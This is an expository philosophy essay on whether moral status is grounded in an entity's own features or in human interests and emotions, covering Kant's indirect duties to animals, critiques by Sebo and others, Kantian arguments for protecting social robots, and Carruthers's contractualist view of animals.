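# Grounding moral status in human interests and emotions: direct and indirect approaches and the problem of variation between people

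## What moral status is, and what "direct" and "indirect" mean

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others have reasons, on its account, to treat it in some ways and not in others. Almost everyone agrees that adult human beings have moral status. Philosophers disagree about whether animals, embryos, plants, species, landscapes and, more recently, robots have it, and about where it comes from. In many theories, the source is in the thing itself, so a dog counts because it can suffer. Other theories start from human beings, and hold that a dog, a forest or a machine deserves consideration because treating it well serves human interests, because people feel for it, or because of the relations they have with it. Theories of this second kind go back at least to Immanuel Kant in the eighteenth century. Writers on robots have taken them up again, partly because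 nobody knows how to check whether a machine has feelings.

### Mattering for one's own sake

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, something has moral status if it matters morally, at least a little, for its own sake. An animal has moral status if there is some moral reason to avoid its suffering for the animal's own sake, whatever follows for anyone else. "Moral standing" means the same thing. DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Moral Status*, illustrate this with a painting and a car. Someone who smashes either for no reason may well act wrongly, but she wrongs the people with a claim on the object, not the object itself. It is a real question whether a person who torments a dog wrongs the dog or only the caretaker who is fond of it.

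An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry made this idea of wronging part of the definition. The newer version treats it as optional for utilitarians, who judge acts by the total welfare they produce. A utilitarian can count the dog's pain in that total without thinking that anyone owes the dog anything. Most of the dispute about human-based theories uses the stronger notion, as does the term "moral patient", which means a being with moral status, one that others can wrong. A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and answer for what it does. Most adults are both, but an infant is a patient and not yet an agent. Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher who defends duties to animals, accepts that animals have no moral obligations, since they cannot step back and assess the principles they act on. But *Fellow Creatures* (Korsgaard 2004) points out that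 it doesn't obviously follow that people have no obligations to animals.

People can also have strong reasons to protect something that has no moral status. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of infants who, if adults treat them without tenderness, may grow up to treat others badly. That would be a reason for tenderness even if infants had no moral status. But it is a reason for the sake of the people they may later mistreat, so it does not give the infants themselves moral status. It is sometimes less clear for whose sake a reason applies. Some contractualists, who derive morality from terms that people could reasonably agree to, argue that a parent may refuse any agreement that leaves a severely impaired child unprotected. Critics doubt that this yields reasons for the child's sake rather than the parent's, and the dispute is still open.

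Moral status is easy to confuse with rights and with the strength of a particular person's reasons. DeGrazia and Millum hold that every sentient being has moral status, but that only some have rights, which protect a being from being sacrificed for the greater good of others. As for reasons, a father has the same reason as any stranger not to kill his child, and a further reason because he is the father. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry counts only the shared reason as part of the child's moral status, because it requires the reasons that make up moral status to be impartial and to hold for every moral agent. This condition is sensible, and it prevents the mistake of thinking that a man's own child has higher moral status than the child next door. But it isn't neutral, because someone who thinks that moral status arises from relationships must either explain how one person's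 bond with an animal gives reasons to strangers, or reject the condition.

### Whose interests?

DeGrazia (2022), in *Robots with Moral Status?*, explains acting for a being's sake in terms of its interests. On this analysis, a being has moral status if and only if it has interests of its own, moral agents have obligations about how they treat it, and those obligations are based on its interests. A cat meets all three conditions. A car needs oil and a painting needs protection from vandals, but neither has interests in this sense, because nothing that happens to it is pleasant or unpleasant for it. Interests therefore require sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, and DeGrazia concludes that sentience is necessary and sufficient for moral status.

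The article *What is sentience?* reaches the same conclusion while using the word "interest" far more generously. It distinguishes five kinds:

- functional interests, such as a car's interest in oil;
- biotic interests, such as a plant's interest in water;
- conscious interests, which arrive with feeling or perception;
- sapient interests, which belong to beings that can think;
- self-conscious interests, which belong to beings aware of themselves.

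Each kind normally includes the ones above it in the list. According to the article, moral standing begins with conscious interests, because a car or a plant has no point of view from which it could care how things go. DeGrazia uses "interests" in a different sense, so the claim that plants have interests is false in his sense but true in the article's, where such interests give plants no moral standing.

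The phrase "interest-based" is even more misleading. DeGrazia defends an "interest-based account" of moral status, and Todorović (2021), in *The Moral Status of Animals*, uses "interest-based approach" in the same way, for the view that sentient animals have moral status because they have interests in their own experiential well-being. These interests belong to the entity itself, such as the cat or the future robot. A human-interest view is nearly the opposite, because it holds that the entity counts because treating it well serves human character, agreement, property or welfare.

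### Several uses of "direct" and "indirect"

In Kant, "direct" and "indirect" describe duties and mark to whom a person owes them. Svoboda defines both kinds in *A Reconsideration of Indirect Duties Regarding Non-Human Organisms*. A moral agent has a direct duty to an entity if and only if the agent morally owes something to that entity itself. An agent has an indirect duty *regarding* an entity if and only if the agent has a direct duty to someone, and that direct duty requires something pertaining to the entity. For example, if you promise your neighbour to feed her cat, you have a direct duty to your neighbour and an indirect duty regarding the cat.

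By definition, every indirect duty depends on a direct duty, so a world without direct duties would contain no duties at all. The definitions also allow an agent to owe the direct duty to themselves, which is how Kant understands kindness to a dog. According to Korsgaard, Kant's reason is that a duty to someone is a constraint that comes from that being's will, and only a being able to legislate morally can impose it. People can also owe a direct duty to a large group. *What is sentience?* gives the example of a tree in a public forest, which stores carbon and helps to keep the air breathable. People may have a duty not to fell it, and they owe that duty to everyone who breathes.

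In 2010 Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, used the same two words to sort arguments about robots, but he drew the distinction differently. In his usage, a direct argument is based on the properties of whatever receives moral consideration, such as a robot's consciousness or an animal's sentience. An indirect argument is based on something about the people who give it, such as the compassion they lose by abusing a robot, their ownership of property, or the value they place on a tree in the garden. Singer's utilitarian case for animals is direct in this sense because it is based on the animal's capacity to suffer, even if a utilitarian never says that anything is owed to the animal. Coeckelbergh meant his own proposal, that moral consideration arises within social relations, as an alternative to both kinds of argument.

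*On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI* (Lima, Zhunis and colleagues, 2021), which reports experiments on how people see systems that generate art, uses the terms in a third way. Lima and colleagues call an approach indirect when it bases a machine's moral patiency on the people who interact with it. They classify the philosopher David Gunkel's relational theory as direct, because it holds that moral status arises in the encounter itself, as a person responds to the robot. They classify Coeckelbergh's theory, also relational, as indirect, because they read it as basing the robot's standing on its value to humans, who are valuable in themselves. Coeckelbergh's theory is therefore indirect in this classification, though another treats it as an alternative to both direct and indirect approaches. Gunkel's theory is called direct even though it expressly denies that moral status depends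 on what the robot is like.

*A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Duties to Animals* (2014) adds another pairing, of direct with intrinsic and indirect with instrumental. Its model of a direct account is Tom Regan's argument that animals have rights because each is the experiencing subject of a life, with a welfare that matters to it whatever its use to others. This pairing uses the same word to describe both whom a duty is to and why anyone has it, though it is a natural way to talk.

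The most useful way to divide theories of moral status is by the source of consideration. Direct approaches, also called entity-based views, derive consideration from features of the entity. Most of these views are based on sentience, though its defenders disagree about why it matters. Van der Deijl (2025), in *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View*, challenges two versions of the view that all and only sentient individuals have moral status. One version explains the importance of sentience by the value of consciousness to the one who has it. Mogensen, in *Once More Without Feeling*, examines autonomy as a possible ground of moral standing in a being without consciousness, but allows that autonomy may require consciousness.

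An indirect approach derives an entity's moral consideration from the moral standing, interests or feelings of humans. It includes human-interest views and human-emotion views. On human-emotion views, the entity counts because people feel sympathy, affection or concern for it, or would under good conditions. Relational views hold that moral standing arises from the relations humans have with the entity and not from its properties alone. They fit the division between direct and indirect less neatly, as the disagreement over Gunkel and Coeckelbergh suggests. All of these views can be called "human-based" where they make status depend on humans.

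### To whom, and why

Korsgaard (2022), in *Précis of fellow creatures*, separates two parts of Kant's position on animals that the word "indirect" tends to merge. The first is that people owe it to themselves, and not to the animals, to treat animals kindly. The second is that they have this duty because cruelty to animals promotes cruelty to other human beings and makes a person less capable of virtue. Someone could accept either part and reject the other, so there are four possible positions.

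| | The duty rests on the entity's own good | The duty rests on something about human beings |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent owes it to the entity** | You owe it to a cat not to hurt her, because pain is bad for her. | Rational agents agree among themselves to give animals rights, and now owe the animals what they agreed. |
| **The agent owes it to a human being** | You owe it to yourself to be gentle with a dog, and gentleness is required because pain is bad for the dog. | You owe it to yourself not to be cruel to a dog, because cruelty would harden you towards people. |

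The top left and bottom right cells hold the familiar positions of DeGrazia and Kant. The position in the bottom left is consistent, though it looks odd at first. A person might think both that self-respect requires gentleness and that the whole point of gentleness is the animal's comfort.

The top right case matters more. Sebo (2019), reviewing Korsgaard's book on animals, describes how such a duty could arise. If rational agents agree with one another to extend rights to beings that cannot reason, the agents are the source of the duties but owe them to the animals. Whether Korsgaard's own theory allows this is disputed. *Korsgaard's Duties towards Animals* (2022) attributes the difficulty to her Kantian assumption that a duty towards someone gets its binding force from a moral law both parties share. Animals take no part in making such a law, so it is hard to see how the duty could be owed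 to them. If the position holds up, a theory can place the source of a duty in human beings and still imply that cruelty wrongs the dog. The label "human-based" does not by itself determine whether a theory denies moral status to what it protects.

### Ground and criterion

The ground of moral status is what makes it true that a being has it, and the criterion is the sign people use in practice to tell whether it does. If sentience is the ground, the criterion for fish might be behaviour. DeGrazia and Millum describe fish that show signs of pain when a noxious chemical touches their lips, and fewer such signs after a dose of morphine. On this view, the behaviour is evidence of the pain that gives the fish moral status. People may also deliberately choose a criterion that doesn't match the ground. Someone might believe that moral status depends on a mental capacity and still recommend that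 everyone treat all human beings as having full status, because people would be tempted to draw the line in self-serving places if the rule were about capacities. DeGrazia writes of "criteria for moral status" where "grounds" would be clearer, and separately discusses how to know whether a robot meets them. Human feelings can be either the ground or the criterion. One person may hold that sympathy makes a dog count, while another holds that sentience does and that sympathy is a fair sign of sentience. The two could agree about every dog they meet, but only the first holds a human-emotion view.

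### Two dogs and a robot

An example will help distinguish the theories. Two dogs have the same capacities: they feel pain equally, enjoy the same things and are equally clever. Ana loves one of them, and the other is a stray. She is also attached to a robot dog. Ben dislikes all three. Chen is mildly fond of the robot and largely indifferent to the two dogs.

On an entity-based view, the two dogs have the same moral status because they share every capacity, whichever capacity turns out to ground that status. The robot's moral status depends on whether it has that capacity, which is a fact about the robot and not about Ana. Ana may still have special reasons to look after her own dog, as a father does with his own child, but these reasons don't give her dog a higher moral status than the stray.

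A human-interest theorist asks what people stand to gain or lose. If Ana owns her dog and the robot, anyone who harms them damages her property. The stray has no owner, so the theorist instead considers how kicking it affects the kicker's character, what rules about strays the neighbours have agreed on, if any, and how having strays around benefits or harms the public. Ben's and Chen's interests count in the same way as Ana's.

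On a human-emotion view, the facts that matter are Ana's love for one dog and her attachment to the robot, Ben's dislike, and Chen's mild fondness for the robot. Nobody loves the stray. Someone who holds this view must decide whose feelings count, and whether to count people's actual feelings or the feelings Ana, Ben and Chen would have if they knew the animals better and thought about them calmly. A relational theorist would instead consider the life Ana shares with her dog and with the robot, and any dealings the three people have with the stray.

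## Kant's argument from human character

The view that kicking a stray dog is wrong because of what it does to the kicker dates from ancient times, as Baranzke notes in *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant* (2004), but its most familiar version comes from Kant. His few remarks on animals are nearly all in two texts. The *Lectures on Ethics*, which are students' notes from his courses, contain a short section on duties to animals, and the *Metaphysics of Morals*, which Kant published himself in 1797, has a few paragraphs on the subject. In *Kantian Ethics and the Animal Turn* (2021), Camenzind advises caution with the lectures because Kant never authorised the notes, although the surviving sets agree closely about animals. This matters because the two texts support different arguments, and the one in the lectures is easier to attack.

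### The old dog

In the lectures Kant describes a dog that has grown too old to work after serving its master faithfully. He says the master ought to keep it until it dies. If the master has it shot because it is no longer useful, he breaks no duty to the dog, but he damages the humane feelings he needs in his dealings with people. Kant's argument relies on a likeness between animals and human beings. Because the dog's service resembles human service, a master who rewards it practises the gratitude he owes to people, while a man who is cruel to animals "becomes hard also in his dealings with men". Kant pointed his students to William Hogarth's engravings of the stages of cruelty, which begin with a child tormenting animals and end in murder. He also told them that butchers and doctors in England did not sit on juries because the sight of death had hardened them.

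In the *Metaphysics of Morals* Kant writes that cruelty to an animal dulls a person's shared feeling of its suffering, and so weakens a natural disposition that is useful to morality between people. Destroying beautiful crystals or plants for no reason also weakens such a disposition, that of loving something without wanting to use it. Kant describes both acts as contrary to a person's duty to himself. As Baranzke points out, he rejects Descartes's view that animals are machines and describes them as having sensation and choice. Kant thinks that people who believe they owe something to a dog understandably but mistakenly confuse the being their duty concerns with the being to whom they owe it.

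### Two arguments

Both texts share a starting point:

1. A person can have a duty only to a being whose own will can bind that person.
2. Animals feel and choose, but they have no will of this kind.
3. So nobody has a duty to a dog.

The causal argument, which is the main one in the lectures, continues like this:

4. People who regularly treat animals badly become more likely to treat human beings badly.
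5. People ought to avoid doing what makes them more likely to treat human beings badly.
6. So people ought to avoid treating animals badly.

Steps 4 to 6 follow Flattery's formulation in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*. Flattery takes step 5 for granted and calls step 4 the crucial premise. Step 4 is a claim about psychology and could turn out to be false.

The argument from duty to oneself starts again from step 3:

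7. Each person has a duty to himself, as a moral being, to keep his moral capacities intact.
8. Cruelty to an animal is contrary to that duty.
9. So a person who is cruel to an animal fails in a duty to himself, even if no other human being ever suffers for it.

Interpreters disagree about step 8. On one reading, cruelty violates the duty because it weakens the cruel person's sympathy. Kant gives this reason himself, and it is still a causal claim, though the effect is now only on the cruel person. On the other reading, the cruel act itself violates the duty, whatever its effect on anyone's feelings. Camenzind holds that the objection that Kant's argument depends on fragile psychology applies only to the lectures. This is right about effects on other people, but the *Metaphysics of Morals* still makes a psychological claim about what cruelty does to the person who commits it.

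### The defence from duties to oneself

Baranzke defends Kant by looking at where the passage on cruelty appears in Kant's book. Kant separates duties to oneself from duties to others, and divides each into perfect duties, which require or forbid particular acts, and imperfect duties, which require a person to adopt an aim but leave some freedom in pursuing it. He places the ban on cruelty among the perfect duties to oneself. Baranzke argues that Kant would have put it with the duties to others if he had mainly wanted to protect other people, and with the imperfect duties if he had wanted people to improve themselves. Kant also thought that duties to oneself come first, because I can recognise an obligation to you only if I can put myself under an obligation. On this reading, cruelty to a dog is a serious matter because it is a failure in the capacity that makes someone a moral being.

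Baranzke also compares an animal's pain with human needs in Kant's ethics. A body, even a human one, cannot create an obligation, so another person's hunger alone does not oblige me to feed her. The obligation comes from the humanity in her and in me, and her hunger is what I have to attend to. An animal's pain has the same role, but the obligation then comes only from my own dignity, while with a hungry person it also comes from hers.

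This is a good answer to the charge that Kant thought animal suffering trivial. But it concedes what most of his critics care about, because they want the dog to have the second source. The order of Kant's chapters can show how much weight he gave to the duty, but it cannot add to his stated reason for it, which is that cruelty dulls sympathy.

Svoboda reaches a similar position by arguing that the causal argument is too weak to establish a duty. Kant elsewhere imagines a benefactor who is cold by temperament and helps people only because he ought to. If such a man can do his duty, then losing one's sympathy makes duty harder but not impossible. The causal argument would then support only the advice that a cruel person will find it harder to behave well later. But Kant writes that people have a *duty* to refrain from cruelty. Svoboda therefore bases the ban on cruelty on a duty to pursue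 one's own moral perfection, which requires everyone to try to develop virtues such as benevolence. This duty forbids anything that weakens these virtues, including knowingly causing unnecessary harm to an animal or a plant. Harm is unnecessary if its purpose is trivial, or if some reasonable and less harmful means would do as well. Svoboda treats the underlying duty as imperfect, where Baranzke insists on a perfect one, but holds that it binds just as strictly.

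These duties are demanding in practice. Kant permits only painless slaughter, forbids working animals beyond their strength, and condemns agonising experiments done for mere speculation when the same end could be achieved without them. According to Camenzind, his demand that owners be grateful to an old horse or dog goes beyond any current welfare law. Several Kant scholars, including Lara Denis, Matthew Altman and Patrick Kain, conclude that indirect duties protect animals about as well as rival theories do.

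Camenzind thinks they overrate the protection, and animal experiments show why. Suppose an experiment has an important purpose, and the researchers have already reduced the animals' suffering as far as they can. Kant would have no further objection. A utilitarian would still compare the remaining suffering with the expected benefit, and might forbid the experiment. Kant cannot make that comparison, because his theory gives the animals' interests no weight of their own.

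### Sebo's dilemma

Sebo (2005), in *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Moral Duties to Animals*, grants for the sake of argument that no animal is rational, and tries to show that Kant's principles give animals direct moral status anyway. Sebo targets Kant's rule that people must always treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means. By "humanity" Kant means rational nature, which an angel or a rational alien could also have. Kant also holds that human beings must think of themselves both as free and rational and as part of nature, with bodies and desires. If only rational nature has direct status, then neither animals nor the natural side of a human being has it. Sebo argues that being attached to a rational nature does not give the natural side status, just as a dog does not gain status by living in the same building as a human being.

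Sebo calls the results ridiculous. I would have a direct duty not to cut off your head, because you need your brain to reason, but only an indirect duty not to cut off your arm. A surgeon would have a direct duty not to anaesthetise a patient, since that suspends her ability to reason, but only an indirect duty not to amputate her limbs against her will. The results also conflict with another of Kant's tests, which asks whether everyone could act on the same principle, because assault fails that test directly.

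To avoid these results, a Kantian has to accept that a desire not to be hurt or maimed can deserve respect even though it comes from our animal side. Reason is then a test that desires must pass, and no longer the only thing that matters. But dogs also want not to be hurt, so Sebo concludes that either the animal side of human beings has the same low status as dogs, or dogs have direct moral status too.

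A Kantian can reply that cutting off your arm against your will shows contempt for your rational nature because it overrides your decision about your own body, even if you can still reason well afterwards. A surgeon who anaesthetises a patient with their consent respects the patient's decision. Baranzke's reading allows this reply, since it makes human bodily needs count through the person who has them. If the reply works, the first half of Sebo's dilemma is less absurd than it looks, at least for adults.

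Infants are a harder case because they have made no decisions for anyone to respect, so the Kantian has to appeal to the reason they will have later. Sebo answers with Peter Singer's example of a prince, who is a potential king but does not yet have the rights of a king. The appeal also does not help a person with a severe mental disability who will never reason in Kant's sense. The argument is therefore more convincing about which human beings Kant's theory protects than about arms and anaesthetics. If a Kantian protects such people because they can suffer, it is difficult to see why the same reason would not also protect dogs.

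The result may no longer be Kant's theory, and Sebo accepts that he disagrees with Kant himself. *Kant on our duties regarding animals* argues instead that adding direct duties to animals would violate basic principles of Kant's ethics. Michael Cholbi derives a duty to promote animal welfare from Kantian ideas, but this duty follows a broadly consequentialist logic, unlike the duties people owe to rational agents.

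### From dogs to robots

In 2016 Kate Darling, who studies the law and ethics of robots, proposed legal protection for social robots, which are built to interact with people as companions. She used Kant's argument, writing that if people who treat animals inhumanely become inhumane, this "logically extends to the treatment of robotic companions". Flattery lists more than a dozen writers who have defended some version of this argument, including Coeckelbergh. He states it by replacing "animals" in steps 4 to 6 with "sentient-like robots", meaning robots that look and behave like beings with feelings. The argument assumes that these robots have no feelings and therefore no moral status. It would not protect machines that don't seem sentient, such as factory arms or washing machines.

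Extending the argument from animals to robots goes further than Kant did. Timmermann (2005), in *When the Tail Wags the Dog*, observes that Kant's examples of lifeless things that people should not destroy are all products of nature, never artefacts. Navon (2021), in *The Virtuous Servant Owner*, argues that a social robot is closer to an animal than to a crystal for this purpose, because it engages people's emotions much as an animal does. Besides cruelty, Navon worries about the effect of commanding robots that manufacturers build to resemble people but also to be owned and to obey. Owners who get used to this may come to treat other people as objects.

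The obvious objection is that dogs can suffer and robots can't. Flattery replies that Kant's argument depends on how people respond to the dog's suffering, not on the suffering itself, and that a robot that staggers and whimpers can provoke the same response.

Paula Sweeney has a better objection. Someone who kicks a robot dog, unlike someone who kicks a real one, believes that nothing is hurt, and so may be getting used only to kicking things that feel nothing. *Reconsidering the Status of Animals in Kant's Ethics* (2004) makes a related point against Kant himself. If the likeness between animals and human beings is morally misleading, it would be more consistent to tell people to stop being misled than to base a duty on their mistake. In the case of robots, people would only need to be reminded that the robot is a machine.

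Flattery's answer is that moral reactions don't pay much attention to beliefs, and there is a fair amount of evidence for this:

- In two experiments by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues in 2007, people were more reluctant to strike or switch off robots that simulated intelligence and emotion.
- Laurel Riek and colleagues found in 2009 that people felt more empathy when they watched videos of someone mistreating a humanlike robot than when the robot did not look human.
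- In a study by Darling and colleagues in 2015, people responded with more empathy to small robot bugs when the researchers presented the bugs as having mental lives.
- Darling also ran workshops in which groups played with robot baby dinosaurs for about 45 minutes. When she then told them to destroy the toys, everyone refused.

Flattery states that the workshops were not controlled experiments. Together with the studies, they make it likely that people can feel for something they know is a machine. But the causal argument also requires that overriding this feeling weakens it, and that the weakening carries over to human beings. A person who learns to ignore a robot's whimpering might lose some sympathy in general, or might just get better at telling robots from dogs. None of these studies followed people long enough to find out which.

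Even if the argument works, it may not favour robots. Flattery points out that if robots that seem sentient endanger the way people treat one another, the safest course is to build as few of them as possible, and it proposes designing robots to seem as little sentient as possible. Good reasons could outweigh this principle, such as when a lifelike robot provides health care that people could not otherwise get. People do not have this choice with dogs, which exist whether or not they endanger human character.

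### Does cruelty spread to people?

Researchers have repeatedly found that cruelty to animals and violence against people tend to occur together. Svoboda refers to a substantial body of research suggesting some connection, and Flattery, citing a 2014 review by Eleonora Gullone, refers to significant empirical support for one. Step 4 is the stronger claim that cruelty to animals makes violence against people more likely.

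Two other explanations would account for the same pattern. Some people may already lack empathy, and hurt both animals and human beings for that reason. Or something in a person's surroundings may lead to both kinds of harm. One study that Flattery cites, by Mark Dadds and colleagues in 2006, examined childhood cruelty to animals together with family conflict and psychopathic traits, either of which could plausibly cause later violence too. If so, a child's cruelty to animals is a useful warning that teachers and social workers should take seriously, but keeping the child away from animals would not protect anyone else. Sweeney makes this objection, and Flattery agrees that the research has not established which way the causation runs.

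Flattery replies that the explanations can be combined. Even if a lack of empathy comes first, repeated cruelty may entrench it. This is plausible, and many people would expect it from what they know of other habits, but it is still a conjecture about the effect in question. To test it, researchers would have to follow children with similar temperaments and homes, some of whom hurt animals and some of whom don't, and see whether the two groups treat people differently later on. Because researchers can't assign children to the groups, some doubt about hidden differences would remain.

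There is less evidence about machines. Flattery, writing in about 2023, knew of no study showing that treating robots badly causes people to treat human beings badly, and relied on comparisons, including one with violent video games. In a 2020 resolution, the American Psychological Association reported that playing such games is associated with more aggressive behaviour and thoughts and with less empathy. But researchers have not established that it leads to violence, and some studies find no increase in aggression. Experiments on serious violence are nearly impossible, since no ethics board would approve a study that let its subjects assault someone, so the lack of proof is weak evidence that there is no such effect. Flattery regards cruelty to animals as the closer comparison, because robots have bodies and characters on a screen do not. This may be right, but it is also difficult to establish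 causation in the research on animals, and the people studied believed that their victims could feel.

Step 4 is currently plausible for animals but little more than a guess for robots. How much this matters depends on how strong a duty the argument is meant to establish. Susan Anderson, who also applies Kant to machines, holds that people should treat such entities respectfully if there is "any chance" that doing otherwise would affect how they behave towards other human beings. That standard is far too strict. As Flattery notes, a general ban on whatever makes people likelier to behave badly would rule out a third drink and stressful jobs such as policing. Kant's remark about doctors raises the same problem. If the sight of death hardens people, surgery carries that risk too, yet nobody thinks surgeons should stop operating. A small or uncertain effect on character gives only a small reason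 to avoid an act, and a modest benefit could outweigh it.

### The person whose character stays the same

A man might torture stray dogs at weekends yet be gentle and fair with people all his life. The causal argument can justify a law that applies to him, because laws must be general and legislators can't tell in advance whose character cruelty will affect. But it can't explain what he does wrong when he is alone and nobody will ever find out.

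Allen Wood, a Kant scholar whom Timmermann quotes, takes this further by supposing that torturing animals made people kinder to one another, perhaps by letting them vent their aggression. The causal argument would then seem to make it a duty to torture puppies. Even if this is unlikely, the example shows that on the causal argument, whether cruelty is forbidden, permitted or required depends on human psychology. The possibility is less far-fetched with robots, since someone might well sell a robot as a harmless outlet for anger. If it worked, the causal argument would imply that people should use it.

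Whether the argument from duty to oneself does better depends on how one reads step 8. Timmermann reads it causally, and compares treating animals decently to writing a cheque. I must write a cheque if that is the only way to repay a debt, but writing cheques is not good in itself. Likewise, treating animals decently is a means of looking after one's own moral capacities, and there would be no duty to do it if neglecting it did not harm those capacities. So if the man's capacities stay intact, he again violates no duty.

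Svoboda's principle is that anyone who knowingly causes unnecessary harm to an organism erodes a virtue or develops a vice. If this is a generalisation about what usually happens to people, the man may be an exception. There are no exceptions if it means that being willing to torture a dog for fun is already a vice, and the man is then vicious however well he treats his neighbours. Baranzke's reading also avoids the problem of exceptions, because it never relied on effects. Both accounts still need duties to oneself, which many philosophers reject because a person who owes something only to himself could, they argue, release himself from the duty.

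They also have to explain why torturing a dog is a vice when scrubbing a floor with the same energy is not. The natural answer is that the dog suffers and the man doesn't care. But then the duty rests partly on the animal's own good, even if the man owes it to himself. Timmermann ends up close to this position. He proposes that animal pain has direct moral weight, but that treating animals humanely could still be primarily a duty to oneself. Kant thought of truthfulness in a similar way, as a duty to oneself even though it usually involves someone else.

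The explanation is incomplete for a robot that feels nothing, because the robot does not suffer. A man who kicked his robot dog because he wrongly believed it was in pain would show the same vice as the man with the strays, but a man who kicks what he takes to be a mere machine shows no indifference to suffering. Sweeney's point about belief is therefore much harder to answer here than it was for the causal argument. Anyone who wants to protect such robots on Kantian grounds has to find evidence for step 4.

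## Arguments from agreement, property and public benefit

Kant's argument concerns the individual's character. Other defenders of human-interest views appeal instead to the rules people would agree to live by, what people own, and what benefits the public.

### Rules that rational agents would accept

Contractualists hold that moral rules are the rules rational agents would agree to under suitable conditions, which they describe in two main ways. John Rawls imagines people choosing rules behind a "veil of ignorance", where they know general facts about psychology and economics but not their own sex, talents, tastes or place in society. Each wants to do well whoever they turn out to be, so they choose rules that are fair to all. T. M. Scanlon lets people know who they are, but supposes that they want above all to reach free agreement. A rule counts as moral if nobody with that aim could reasonably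 reject it.

Carruthers (1992), in *Contractualism and Animals*, argues that animals have no moral standing on either version. A later essay, Carruthers's *The Animals Issue*, makes the steps easier to see:

1. Moral rules are the ones that rational agents would agree on to govern how they treat one another.
2. These agents can't appeal to moral beliefs while they negotiate, because morality is what the agreement produces.
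3. So each of them can demand only protections that serve their own interests.
4. A dog is not a rational agent. It takes no part in the agreement, and nobody who does take part will turn out to be a dog.
5. So nobody has grounds to demand standing for dogs, and the rules will not give them any.

A rational agent, in this sense, can govern its behaviour by general rules, such as a rule against lying, and can think about what would happen if most of its community adopted them. Rational Martians would have full moral standing. Carruthers assumes for the sake of argument that most animals are conscious and can suffer, so his conclusion does not depend on doubts about animal minds.

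Some critics would appoint a few of the people behind the veil to speak for animals, as a lawyer may speak for a pet when an owner's will is in dispute. Carruthers answers that nobody would have a reason to appoint such representatives unless they already believed that animals deserve protection, a belief that step 2 rules out. It would also be hard to limit representation to animals, since mountains and ancient buildings could have representatives too.

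Tom Regan proposed instead that the veil should hide people's species from them. Carruthers replies that the veil hides facts that people widely agree are morally irrelevant, such as race and sex, and that most people don't think species is one of them. This lets ordinary moral opinion settle whom the rules protect, although step 2 was meant to keep moral opinion out. Carruthers sees the difficulty and turns to Scanlon's version, which can explain why sex is irrelevant, because women would veto a rule that favoured men. The same explanation doesn't extend to species, since no animal can veto a rule that favours humans.

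That is true, but it shows only that animals can't defend themselves in the negotiation. The advocacy organisation Animal Ethics distinguishes who makes the contract from whom it protects, and these can differ, as when parents draw up a will for their children. Norcross argues that all the well-known versions of social contract theory beg the question against animals. This objection has some force, because Step 3 restricts everyone to demands on their own behalf, and anyone who already thinks that a dog's pain matters will reject that restriction. A contractualist can answer that a theory meant to explain where morality comes from can't start by assuming some of it. Contractualists can therefore use the argument to decide what to think about dogs, but it gives other people little reason to agree with them.

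### The protection that remains

People who have no direct duty to a dog may still have a duty to its owner not to hurt it, because the dog is the owner's property. Carruthers points out that this duty does not protect strays, wild animals, or a dog whose owner beats it.

The feelings of animal lovers may support broader protection for animals. People may have a duty not to distress animal lovers by making animals suffer, just as the owner of an attractive old building may have a duty not to knock it down because so many people enjoy it. But the duty gives way to serious needs, and it mainly covers what happens in public. On this argument, people who hate the thought of factory farms can think about something else, as can people who hate the thought of their neighbours' sex lives. Animal lovers also can't veto every rule that neglects animals. Others care just as deeply about how people dress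 or worship, and no rule would survive if strong feelings were enough for a veto.

Carruthers admits that this leaves something out, and illustrates it with Astrid, a rich astronaut who leaves the solar system forever with her cat and the *Mona Lisa*. She gets bored and uses one of them as a dartboard, and nobody will ever know. He is prepared to grant that she does nothing wrong if she chooses the painting, but not if she chooses the cat.

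In *Contractualism and Character*, another chapter of the 1992 book, Carruthers explains the difference by what the act reveals about Astrid. Contractors know that people often act without time to calculate and that everyone sometimes needs help, so they would agree to cultivate sympathy as well as to follow rules. Astrid has failed to do her share, and is open to criticism even though she will never meet another human being. This avoids a problem with Kant's causal argument, which implies that a man whose cruelty never spreads to people does nothing wrong. It also allows that a kind person helps a cat for the cat's sake, even though the contractors' reason for wanting such people around has to do with human beings.

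Carruthers's view gives animals little protection. He holds that laboratory technicians who test detergents on animals, and farmhands whose work causes suffering, show no cruelty, because they are earning a living and can keep their feelings about animals separate from their feelings about people. Slowly strangling dogs may show nothing bad about anyone's character in a society where people do it to improve the meat. He considers hunting for sport worse, because its pleasures are "trivial in comparison to the suffering that they cause".

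This last judgement is hard to reconcile with the rest. If an animal's suffering has no weight of its own, it's unclear what the hunter's pleasure is trivial compared with. Carruthers could say that a person of ordinary sympathy would weigh the pleasure against the suffering, and that contractors want people to have such sympathy. But such a person might well make the same comparison about testing a new shampoo, whose benefits Carruthers agrees are trivial, and object to the practice even while excusing the technician.

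Boonin-Vail, in *Contractarianism Gone Wild*, argues that the same premises support much stronger limits on how people may treat animals. People behind the veil of ignorance don't know whether factory farming will distress them, so they have a self-interested reason to guard against that distress. Carruthers would reply that they should prefer a society in which fewer people feel this distress. Carruthers concludes that concern for animals diverts moral energy from helping starving people and that society should "roll back the tide" of it.

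### Infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities

Infants, people with advanced dementia and people with severe cognitive disabilities can't negotiate rules either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* sets out the objection that follows, which philosophers call the argument from marginal cases. If a lack of reason justifies denying animals direct moral status, it also justifies denying it to these people. But nothing justifies denying it to them, so a lack of reason doesn't justify denying it to animals.

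Carruthers rejects the first premise. He doesn't think imagining their own old age would lead contractors to protect people with dementia, partly because some people say they would rather die than live in that condition, and partly because he doubts that someone at the end of such a decline is still the same person. His main argument concerns social stability. Contractors want rules that people can live with peacefully and without brainwashing, and human beings generally love their children and ageing parents as much as anything. If the rules protected a baby only as they protect a cherished possession, the state could use the baby in a painful medical experiment and compensate the parents. Parents would resist, with violence if necessary, and others would join them. Contractors can foresee this, so they will give moral standing to every human being.

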